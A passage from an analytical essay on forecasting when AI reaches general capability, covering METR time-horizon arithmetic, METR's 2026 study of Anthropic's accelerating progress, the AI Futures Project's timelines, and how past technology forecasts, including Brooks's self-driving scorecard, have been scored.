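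Suppose instead that the users are skilled, keen and free to try anything, so that a capable technology would have only a 20% chance of spreading slowly. The same observation then raises the probability to 83%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a failure inside an AI company is more informative than one in a hospital. OpenAI's researchers have early access to the best models, budgets to run them and every reason to hand over tedious work. When their agents fail to finish more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, most of the failures must come from the models, the tools, or instructions that leave out what a colleague would know, rather than from slow-moving institutions.

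All three can improve, but at different speeds. Better models may arrive within months, whereas an organisation may need years to write down what its staff know and to reorganise their work around agents. Forecasters should therefore expect widespread use to lag behind capability, and shouldn't take a low adoption figure as a sign that AI progress has stalled.

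## From a trend to a date for general capability

To turn a trend into a date, a forecaster needs three assumptions: how far AI has come, how fast it is improving, and what level would count as general capability. METR's time horizon makes the calculation easy because it grows by doubling:

wait = doubling time × log₂(target level / present level)

### From 16 hours to a month of work

Suppose the present level is 16 hours, the lower bound METR gave for Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon in March 2026, and the target is 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. The target is 10.4 times the present level, or 3.4 doublings away. At four months per doubling, reaching it would take about 14 months, until May 2027. At seven months per doubling, it would take about 24 months, until March 2028.

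The table changes one level at a time.

| Present level | Target | Doublings | Wait at 4 months each | Wait at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 167 hours (a work-month) | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| 40 hours, as reported for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 | 167 hours | 2.1 | 8 months | 14 months |
| 16 hours | 2,000 hours (a work-year) | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |
| 29 minutes (16 hours divided by 33) | 167 hours | 8.4 | 34 months | 59 months |

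An error in the starting or target level shifts the forecast date by a fixed number of months, however distant the target is. If the true starting level is half the estimate, the date is one doubling time later. An error in the doubling time changes the wait in proportion to its length, so it matters more for distant targets.

The last row allows for Naam's estimate that benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as the horizons in OpenAI's real work. A factor of 33 adds about five doublings, or 20 months at the faster pace and 35 at the slower one. The row is approximate because Naam's 33-fold gap is for 80% success, while the 16-hour figure is for 50%. The gap at 50% was nearer 18-fold, which would add a little over four doublings.

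This correction assumes that the gap stays the same size. If real work improves more slowly than test results, the forecaster has to extend the real-work trend instead, and a forecast from OpenAI's records then depends heavily on the success rate. The 50% horizon on the company's research tasks more than doubled between March and October 2026, and at that pace it would reach a work-month in about two and a half years. The 80% horizon barely grew, and at that pace it would take 18 years. But that estimate is fragile, because it falls to less than six years if October's 80% horizon was 24 minutes instead of 16.

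The target is the least certain of the three assumptions. A system with a 50% horizon of 167 hours would still fail half of METR's month-long technical tasks. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% would add more than two doublings for Claude Mythos Preview. Other fields may need more, because the gap METR found between software and computer use in 2025 amounts to five to seven doublings. No level on a software scale marks when a system can do most kinds of intellectual work, so forecasters have to choose a level and justify it.

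### Detecting a change of pace

The choice between a four-month and a seven-month doubling time depends on whether AI progress sped up in 2024 and whether the faster pace has lasted. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the speedup to around April 2024 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). After that date, the best score rose by about 15 points a year, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier pace of about 8 points a year. By the rule of thumb that a five-point gain doubles the time horizon, the earlier pace gives a doubling time of seven and a half months and the later pace gives four. The two columns in the table therefore roughly match the paces before and after the speedup.

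Analysts can look for such a break by fitting a line that is allowed to bend once:

score = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − t₀)

Before the break date t₀, the last term is zero and the score grows by b a year. Afterwards it grows by b + c a year. The analyst tries many break dates, keeps the one with the smallest errors, and checks whether the bent line improves on a straight one by enough to justify the extra constants. Adding a bend somewhere will usually improve the fit a little even when the data are a steady trend plus random noise, so the improvement has to be larger than the search would produce by chance.

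Epoch AI also tried other explanations on four measures of capability. On three of them, a separate straight line for reasoning models fitted best, starting higher than the line for other models and rising two to three times as fast. The fourth, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration. Several other accelerating curves fitted each measure about as well, so Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate. It also could not isolate the cause, because developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer around the time they introduced reasoning. OpenAI's first reasoning model came out in September 2024, five months after the break that Epoch found in the ECI. Either something else started the acceleration, or the data are too sparse to date it to within a few months.

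The period used as a baseline also affects the result. Suppose an index gains 8 points in one year, 15 in the next and 28 in the third. An analyst could correctly report the third year's gain as 1.9 times the second year's or as 2.4 times the average of the first two.

A single company's scores can also overstate the pace of progress at the frontier, because the company may be catching up. If it starts 5 points behind the best models and draws level while they gain 15 points, its own score rises by 20. That is a third faster than the frontier, even though the frontier has not sped up.

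Including unreleased models can change the slope too. Companies finish training a model some time before they release it, so internal scores are more current than public ones. But an analyst who dates old models by release and new ones by the end of training will overestimate the recent pace. If the delay is three months, 15 points gained over a year would appear as 15 points in nine months, or 20 points a year.

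### METR's study of Anthropic

Catching up and unreleased models both matter in the most detailed outside study so far of an AI company's pace, which METR published on 5 November 2026. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

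The data included benchmark scores for internal models, training compute, efficiency gains, headcount, code output and staff surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems) quotes METR's main conclusions. METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

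The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Put another way, Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as finding that the company made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before October 2025.

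The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative choices of method and data. It was 1.4 when all developers' models were included. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Either way, 1.9 is an estimate for one company, so a forecaster cannot apply it to the whole industry.

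The scores of three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026, also matter. As Zvi notes, someone looking only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a related objection from Toby Ord, that Mythos came from a much larger training run and larger runs usually bring a one-off gain. Allowing for such a gain lowers the estimate from 1.9 to about 1.4.

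If a company used to gain 10 points a year and has just gained 19, its pace appears to have risen 1.9-fold. If 5 of those points came from a one-off jump, only 14 reflect its continuing pace. But if the company will keep making such jumps, they belong in the trend. Three models are not many to judge from, and several more at the same scale would help show whether it will.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic let it publish. The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to check whether Anthropic had merely caught up with its rivals. Rodriguez reports that he had expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced.

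### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Most of the reasoning behind the 80% is in the evidence that Anthropic redacted. The company had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and METR had the right to disclose that it had done so. Anthropic said the information could accelerate other AI developers. In a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

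Outsiders therefore have to treat the 80% as the judgement of people who saw good data. Their judgement deserves more weight than an outsider's guess, but METR's team disagreed about parts of the evidence, and nobody else can repeat the analysis.

The public evidence for AI's role comes largely from staff, who told METR that AI had greatly increased their productivity. Such reports are hard to convert into a pace of progress. In an earlier survey on the use of AI tools, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast but said the value of their work had increased only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how much earlier self-reports had differed from measured results.

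Code output has the same problem. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that this implies researchers' effective output more than doubled, if a line of code is as useful as before. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions.

Even an accurate productivity figure would differ from the pace of progress, because research also needs computing power for experiments. If progress rises with the square root of research labour, researchers would have to be 2.9 times as productive to make progress 1.7 times as fast. Users of Anthropic's best internal model reported a 12-fold productivity gain. If a gain that large made progress only 1.7 times as fast, progress would depend very weakly on labour, rising with roughly its fifth root. It is more likely that the 12-fold figure is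 too high, though both explanations could be true.

Anthropic had promised extra precautions once AI sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Its August risk report said progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. According to Rodriguez, METR got 1.97 from the company's private numbers. METR's uncertainty is too wide to distinguish that figure from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold.

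### Why other work may not speed up as much

METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. These are also the easiest tasks to train models on, so progress on benchmarks could speed up much more than progress on work that depends on judgement.

General capability requires both well-specified tasks and tasks that depend on judgement, so its date depends on whichever takes longer. Suppose that, at the historical pace, well-specified tasks need two more years of progress and judgement tasks need five. If progress doubles in speed only on well-specified tasks, they will take one year, but general capability will still be five years away. If progress on judgement tasks also becomes 1.5 times as fast, general capability will be three years and four months away. A forecaster who applies the doubled pace to both kinds of task will predict two and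 a half years.

Benchmarks can also miss progress. Rodriguez cites METR's observation that mathematics scores had not begun to rise much faster, even as AI systems began to solve famous open problems. So AECI could be too high or too low as a measure of wider progress. The better evidence so far about which it is comes from METR's November update, in which tasks requiring judgement lagged behind.

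### The AI Futures Project's six methods

The forecasting group that published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI takeoff, responded to METR's study within a week. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts two milestones. The first, a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), is reached roughly when a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. The second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

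All the forecasters on the team now expect SAR in 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody substantially slows AI development on purpose. Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone on the team, had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Lifland and colleagues started by converting METR's two estimates into one number, the acceleration caused by AI. The simplest version takes 80% of the extra 0.9 and adds it back to the old pace: 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. They then used six methods to get a date for SAR:

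| Method | What the forecasters extended | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing research directions, in a straight line at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Workers' own estimates of how much AI helps them, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
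| Uplift per ECI point | The growing boost to software research from each extra point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | A feedback loop in which AI improves AI software | Some time in 2027, if such a loop can run away |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulated futures that match a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | Median of February 2027 |

The two dates for research taste differ because only one calculation allows for uncertainty in its constants. The date based on uplift per ECI point is December if we assume that workers' estimates are accurate, or July if we assume that AI had contributed nothing meaningful a year earlier.

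The last method takes many simulated futures from the group's older model, discards those that do not match METR's result, and uses the dates when SAR arrives in the rest. It gives the earliest date because it includes further acceleration from automation and the remaining futures usually start with better research taste. The date is later if the futures must also match an estimated 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026.

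The agreement between the six is weaker than it looks. At least three of them rely on the recent acceleration, so an error in METR's estimate would shift them together. The labour method relies on self-reports, which Lifland and colleagues think may be too optimistic. It also calls for caution because respondents to METR's survey expected growth to slow. They thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, but expected only 2.5 in March 2027. That is growth of 54% followed by 25%, whereas exponential growth would stay at the same percentage.

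The date that the automation method gives depends on which curve is fitted. Anthropic reported in September that Claude led under 1% of its AI research and development work in February and 26% in August, under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. A straight line through the two figures reaches 100% in early 2028, while an S-curve through 1% and 26% passes 90% in February 2027. Neither date would mark full automation, since Naam points out that Anthropic's chart of these figures shows no tasks that Claude completed without people. There is no data yet on the step from leading a task under supervision to doing it alone, so forecasters have to guess how long it will take.

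### What to do with a result the model thought unlikely

METR's result was very unlikely under the group's older model. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive one, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026.

A forecaster who trusted that model should have been reluctant to believe the result. Suppose METR had an 80% chance of reporting so large an acceleration if it was real, and a 10% chance of reporting it by mistake if it was not. These figures are invented. Starting from 4%, the probability that the acceleration is real rises only to:

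(0.04 × 0.8) / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%

Lifland and colleagues instead concluded that their model was probably wrong and began looking for the reason. That is defensible, because a team with inside access had just examined the question directly, and the 4% came from a model with many uncertain assumptions. But if the model is wrong, its filtered version is doubtful too, because removing simulated futures that disagree with one observation can't correct a mistake that all the remaining futures share.

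Zvi notes that Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier, and he hadn't expected so many forecasters to be surprised. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year and said he was seriously wrong.

The dates have also moved a long way in both directions. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's model put a nearly autonomous programmer in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034, according to Isshiki's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. Those milestones differ from SAR, so the dates are not directly comparable, but the group changed its expectations by several years after eleven months of evidence. The current dates will probably move again, in either direction.

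### Whether AI progress can sustain itself

Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve AI. He argued on the economist Noah Smith's blog in September that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

The simplest model of such a loop is a series. One unit of progress makes researchers more effective, which brings r further units. Those bring r² more, and so on. If r is below 1, the total is finite:

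total progress = 1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

If the loop needs to be five to ten times stronger to reach r = 1, then r is now between 0.1 and 0.2. At that strength, the loop would add 11% to 25% to progress from other causes, which is useful but far from an explosion. If r were above 1, each round of improvement would be larger than the last, and progress would accelerate until something else limited it.

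METR's later study suggests that AI was adding more than Naam had allowed for in his estimate. It does not give r, because a 1.7-fold acceleration could be a single gain from better tools that then levels off. To measure the strength of the loop, researchers need to know how much the acceleration grows with each further gain in capability. The rise from an estimated 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November is evidence of this kind, but both values are rough and only six months apart. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months, although its view changed several times as it learned more.

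According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but their analysis leaves open how much came from AI. The pace should fall when spending growth slows if money is the main cause, but it could continue or increase if AI is.

Their finding need not contradict METR's confidence about training compute, because a company can spend more on staff, experiments and data while its training compute grows at the same rate as before. The two explanations also overlap. When Anthropic pays to run thousands of copies of Claude on research tasks, an economist may count the cost as an input, while METR counts the result as acceleration from AI. Separating them would require knowing how much the company would have achieved by spending the same money on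 something else, and that evidence is not public.

### The slower forecasts

Other forecasters put general AI decades away. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If AGI does arrive by then, the median expert expects it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, had a median of 2047.

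| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | SAR | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Zvi | SAR | Under 50% in 2027 |
| Shlegeris | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | Company target of March 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AGI | Median of 2050, if before 2100 |
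| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | AGI | Median of 2047, if before 2100 |

Zvi's figure comes from *Quickly, There's No Time*, where he agreed that superintelligence in 2027 is a realistic possibility but objected to treating it as the baseline.

Different definitions explain some of the gap. SAR concerns one occupation inside AI companies, where work is unusually easy to test and every tool is available. The institute's AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A company could have its automated researcher years before AI could match a good lawyer, teacher or manager in all of their work.

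But TED-AI is at least as demanding as the institute's AGI, since it must beat top experts, not just very good ones. The AI Futures forecasters still give it roughly an even chance of arriving before 2028. Different definitions therefore can't be the main reason the forecasts are two decades apart.

The experts answered the surveys before GPT-6 Astra appeared and six months before METR's study, and some of them would probably give earlier dates now. But their forecasts would have to change a great deal to close the gap.

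If the time horizon kept doubling every seven months, it would double about 41 times between 2026 and 2050, growing from 16 hours to billions of years of human work, far beyond any sensible target. Anyone who expects AGI around 2050 must therefore think that the trend will slow greatly, or that the time horizon doesn't measure much of what professionals do.

The AI Futures forecasters assume the opposite on both points. They expect the pace to hold or increase until AI can do AI research, and automated researchers to develop the remaining abilities soon afterwards. The second assumption has less evidence behind it. METR's data cover well-specified tasks, and no one has yet observed an automated researcher training a model to do work that has no reliable score.

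Even if both assumptions hold, their forecast could also fail because of a deliberate slowdown, which it excludes. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a call for a voluntary slowdown by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. If the companies carry it out and SAR does not arrive in 2027, the missed date will be weak evidence of how fast AI could have improved.

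## How past forecasts of this kind turned out

People have predicted when new technologies would arrive for decades, and many of the predicted dates have passed. Published hit rates for such forecasts range from 14% to 89%, partly because some forecasters were better than others and partly because the people checking the forecasts used very different rules.

### How to score a forecast

Nobody can score a forecast that almost any later event would confirm. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) gives "robotics will become more important" as an example. A forecast that driverless ground vehicles will do a specific military supply job by a stated year is worth checking because it can turn out wrong.

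If the forecaster gave probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score:

score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

A score means little without a baseline, the score a simple rule would have earned on the same questions. Suppose a fifth of the events on a list happen. Someone who answers 20% every time scores 0.16 without knowing anything about the individual technologies. A forecaster who scores 0.12 has cut that error by a quarter, and one who scores 0.20 has done worse than the rule. For a quantity such as solar capacity, a natural baseline is to assume that the recent growth rate continues, which would have been more accurate than the International Energy Agency's scenarios.

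Forecasters who give ranges also need to be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of their 80% intervals should contain the outcome. The intervals should be narrow enough to be informative too, since one from 0% to 100% on a benchmark always contains the score.

Scoring forecasts before their deadline biases the results. Suppose forecasters predict that a hundred events will happen in 2030, and half will happen earlier and half later. A reviewer in 2026 may find events that came early but can't find any that came late, because the deadline hasn't passed. The forecasters will seem to have underestimated the pace of progress, even though their errors balance out.

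### Three reviews of old forecasts

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Albright had a panel of technologists and futurists judge the list. The panel rated fewer than half the forecasts good and timely. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, compared with 50% or less in each of the other eight fields.

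*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only two, method and time span, had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when an event would happen, while expert judgement was best at predicting whether it would happen. Forecasts over shorter time spans were more accurate. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too early as too late.

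The most favourable result comes from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), which assessed 81 forecasts about 2020 from five works published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a war novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology had reached readiness level 8, gone on sale, or entered even experimental use anywhere in the world. The scientists could give partial credit.

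| Study | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Albright | A panel judged the forecast good and timely | Under 50% overall, about 80% for computing and communications |
| Fye and colleagues | The event came within 30% of the forecast's time span, either side of the predicted year | 38–39% for spans up to 10 years, 14% for longer ones |
| Kott and Perconti, average | Ready by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
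| Kott and Perconti, at least half right | A credit of 0.5 or more | 81% |
| Kott and Perconti, right direction | Research had advanced significantly and was still active | 89% |

These percentages aren't comparable because the studies define a correct forecast differently. Suppose someone predicted in 1996 that a certain kind of drone would exist in 2020, and it was ready in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count that as correct, because the drone existed by 2020. Fye and colleagues would count it as a miss, because their rule required the drone to become ready between about 2013 and 2027.

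The 89% figure is the least demanding, since a forecast could count toward it even if the predicted system did not exist. The figure may still matter to someone choosing research to fund. The National Academies similarly hold that a technology forecast can succeed without being accurate.

Kott and Perconti also removed vague statements and dropped the forecasters' caveats, so "possible if research goes well" became "will be available". They published two years before the deadline. They say a more serious limitation is that they didn't count technologies that appeared but that no one on their list had predicted. And since nearly all the statements were forecasts that something would exist, a high score could reflect skill or a preference for safe predictions.

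They cite a smaller study by Parente and Anderson-Parente with a clearer baseline. It covered 18 scenarios for mental health care over thirty years, nine that forecasters expected to happen and nine that they expected not to. The forecasters got 13 right. Tossing a coin would get nine right on average, and 13 or more about 5% of the time.

All three larger studies found that forecasts about computing did better than most. In Kott and Perconti's sample, average accuracy was 87% for technologies that gather or process information and 65% for those with mainly physical effects, such as guns, armour and vehicles. Albright suggested that computers were easier to forecast because their steady gains in capability and falls in cost were already visible in 1967. If he was right, the advantage should shrink when a trend changes speed, as the AI trend did in 2024.

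### Forecasts of AI since late 2024

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, published a review of recent AI forecasts, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He concluded that most people had expected slower progress than occurred over the previous 18 months. Many of the forecasts came from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members include AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd joined the panel in August 2025.

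| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
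| Share of work tasks assisted by AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | OpenAI claimed a solution in September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. But the errors varied a lot in size. Revenue passed the forecast about half a year early, and the work-task forecast was off by less than two percentage points, while FrontierMath scores reached roughly the level Todd forecast for 2030 more than three years early.

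Epoch AI's corrections to FrontierMath explain some of the jump to 94%, but Todd's forecast was still too low. The 40% score came before the corrections and was already higher than the figure Todd had forecast for a year later.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace of 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread benchmark scores, because he didn't appreciate that going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. In log-odds, the first step is 0.7 and the second is 0.8. His two FrontierMath forecasts implied a rise of about one unit of log-odds a year after 2026, but the actual score rose from 40% to 94%, more than three units, in about nine months.

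Three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell inside his intervals, and he underestimated the pace of progress in the other two. This is very weak evidence about his calibration, because if these were 80% intervals, a calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer out of five about 26% of the time. Two of the three successes were also provisional in October. Todd had predicted an 80% time horizon of six hours and frontier AI revenue of $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, and he thought the revenue figure might prove too high.

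The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* supports his general direction, since it also judged that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. But a median does not show which experts were right. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

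Todd found that superforecasters underestimated AI more than experts did. The difference may be specific to AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

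### Unsolved mathematics

Forecasts about mathematics missed by the widest margin. According to Todd, a December 2024 survey by the research group AI Impacts asked over a thousand AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The median answer was about 2054. The median expert in Murphy and colleagues' study gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027.

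In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Todd notes that confirming the result could take several years. If it is confirmed, his 7% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.86, close to the worst possible score of 1, while the panel's forecast of 60% by 2040 gets 0.16. But the panel's forecast covered 13 more years, so its better score doesn't show that the panel expected the result so soon.

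Some people expected faster progress on the same question than actually occurred. *2025 in AI predictions*, a list of graded forecasts, includes one from Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, but none did. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, did better with a July 2025 prediction that Gary Marcus dismissed as fantasy.

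Todd thinks AI company leaders were usually only a little too optimistic, and that what they promised in six months took six to 18 months, or up to three times as long. Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025 was further off, and is graded mostly false on the list.

### How the authors of AI 2027 graded it

The AI Futures Project released *AI 2027* in April 2025 with many predictions for specific dates, and began grading them less than a year later. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that quantitative measures had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Todd cites the group's later estimate of 70% to 90%.

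These percentages imply longer delays for later events. An event that the scenario places in October 2027, 30 months after publication, would come in February 2029 at 65% of the pace. At 70% to 90%, it would come between January and November 2028. These dates assume a constant ratio, but progress in the scenario accelerates sharply in 2027, so the early months are weak evidence about its most important claims.

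The average also hides errors in both directions. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. But the AI Futures Project had overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research in early 2025. It explained in a reply to a reader that METR's trial, in which AI slowed programmers down, had not yet come out. Its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year. Another reply, on Second Thoughts, similarly attributes the low grade on this measure mostly to the revised starting level rather than to slow growth afterwards. The grade therefore depends on how much AI was speeding up research, which nobody has measured well.

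It is also debatable whether progress slower than the scenario counts as a failed forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said that its timeline was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing, and that adding detail makes any scenario less likely to come true. Todd describes the scenario as a modal forecast, meaning the most likely path. A forecaster can consider 2027 the most likely year for an event and still think it will probably happen later, if the chances are spread over many later years.

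Grading each part of a forecast separately can show where it went wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* does this for Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model and a later one by Tom Davidson. Cotra's model estimated when AI developers could afford enough computing power for very capable AI. Both models were close on the growth in spending and on how much computing power a dollar would buy. But they ignored the growing length of training runs, so they could still underestimate the total computing power used for training.

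### Driverless cars and Brooks's scorecard

Car and technology executives made some of the best-known failed forecasts in AI. Rodney Brooks collected twenty of their predictions about self-driving cars from 2017, each with a target date. Brooks (2026) reports in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that eighteen had reached their target dates by the end of 2025 and none had come true.

Brooks published his own dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has graded them every year since. Most give the earliest year something could happen. Such a prediction fails only if the event comes early, so it counts as correct even if the event never happens. The executives' predictions could fail only if the event came late. Brooks's far better record is therefore partly due to the form of his predictions, and the gap between each predicted date and the outcome is more informative than the number he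 got right.

| Event, as predicted in 2018 | Earliest date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities | 2025 | Waymo in 10 cities by March 2026 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo in 14 cities in September 2026 |
| Driverless taxis that go anywhere within part of a major city | 2032 | A service much like this in San Francisco by the end of 2024 |
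| Electric cars reach 30% of US sales | 2027 | About 8% in 2025 |
| A new "next big thing" in AI after deep learning | 2023 | Large language models, in 2023 |
| A laboratory robot that carries a parcel from a vehicle into a house | 2025 | No demonstration by January 2026 |

His clearest miss is the third row. He expected such a service no earlier than 2032, and Waymo had something very like it about eight years sooner. Brooks is reluctant to count this as a full miss, because Waymo's cars rely on remote staff when they get stuck. He has a point about how independent the cars are. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, cars sent staff repeated requests to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights, and the backlog left some cars blocking junctions. But it is fairer to count the forecast as a miss, because passengers can take a taxi with nobody at the wheel, and Hubbard (2026),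 in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026 alone.

Brooks was too optimistic about several other things. He calls his electric car prediction "way too optimistic", although it will almost certainly prove correct as worded. He had hoped that talking assistants with long-term memory would be in general use by 2025, and now says he was wrong. He predicted when the next big thing would come and that its key paper already existed, but he did not know it would be large language models.

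Brooks's prediction about 50 cities looks less safe than it did in January, when Waymo was in five and he thought a fast enough expansion unlikely. Waymo was in ten cities by March (Liberal.gr, *Waymo*) and 14 by September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). To prove Brooks wrong, driverless taxis would have to reach 36 more of the biggest cities in the following 16 months. By then, Waymo will be in 32 cities if it keeps adding nine every eight months, or about 110 if the total keeps multiplying by 2.8 over the same interval.

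A technology can grow quickly and still have a tiny share of its market. According to Liberal.gr, Waymo's paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, doubling about every six and a half months. Uber completed about 13.5 billion trips in 2025, or about 260 million a week, so Waymo's March 2026 figure was about 0.2% of Uber's weekly average.

### Whether tasks come early and deployment comes late

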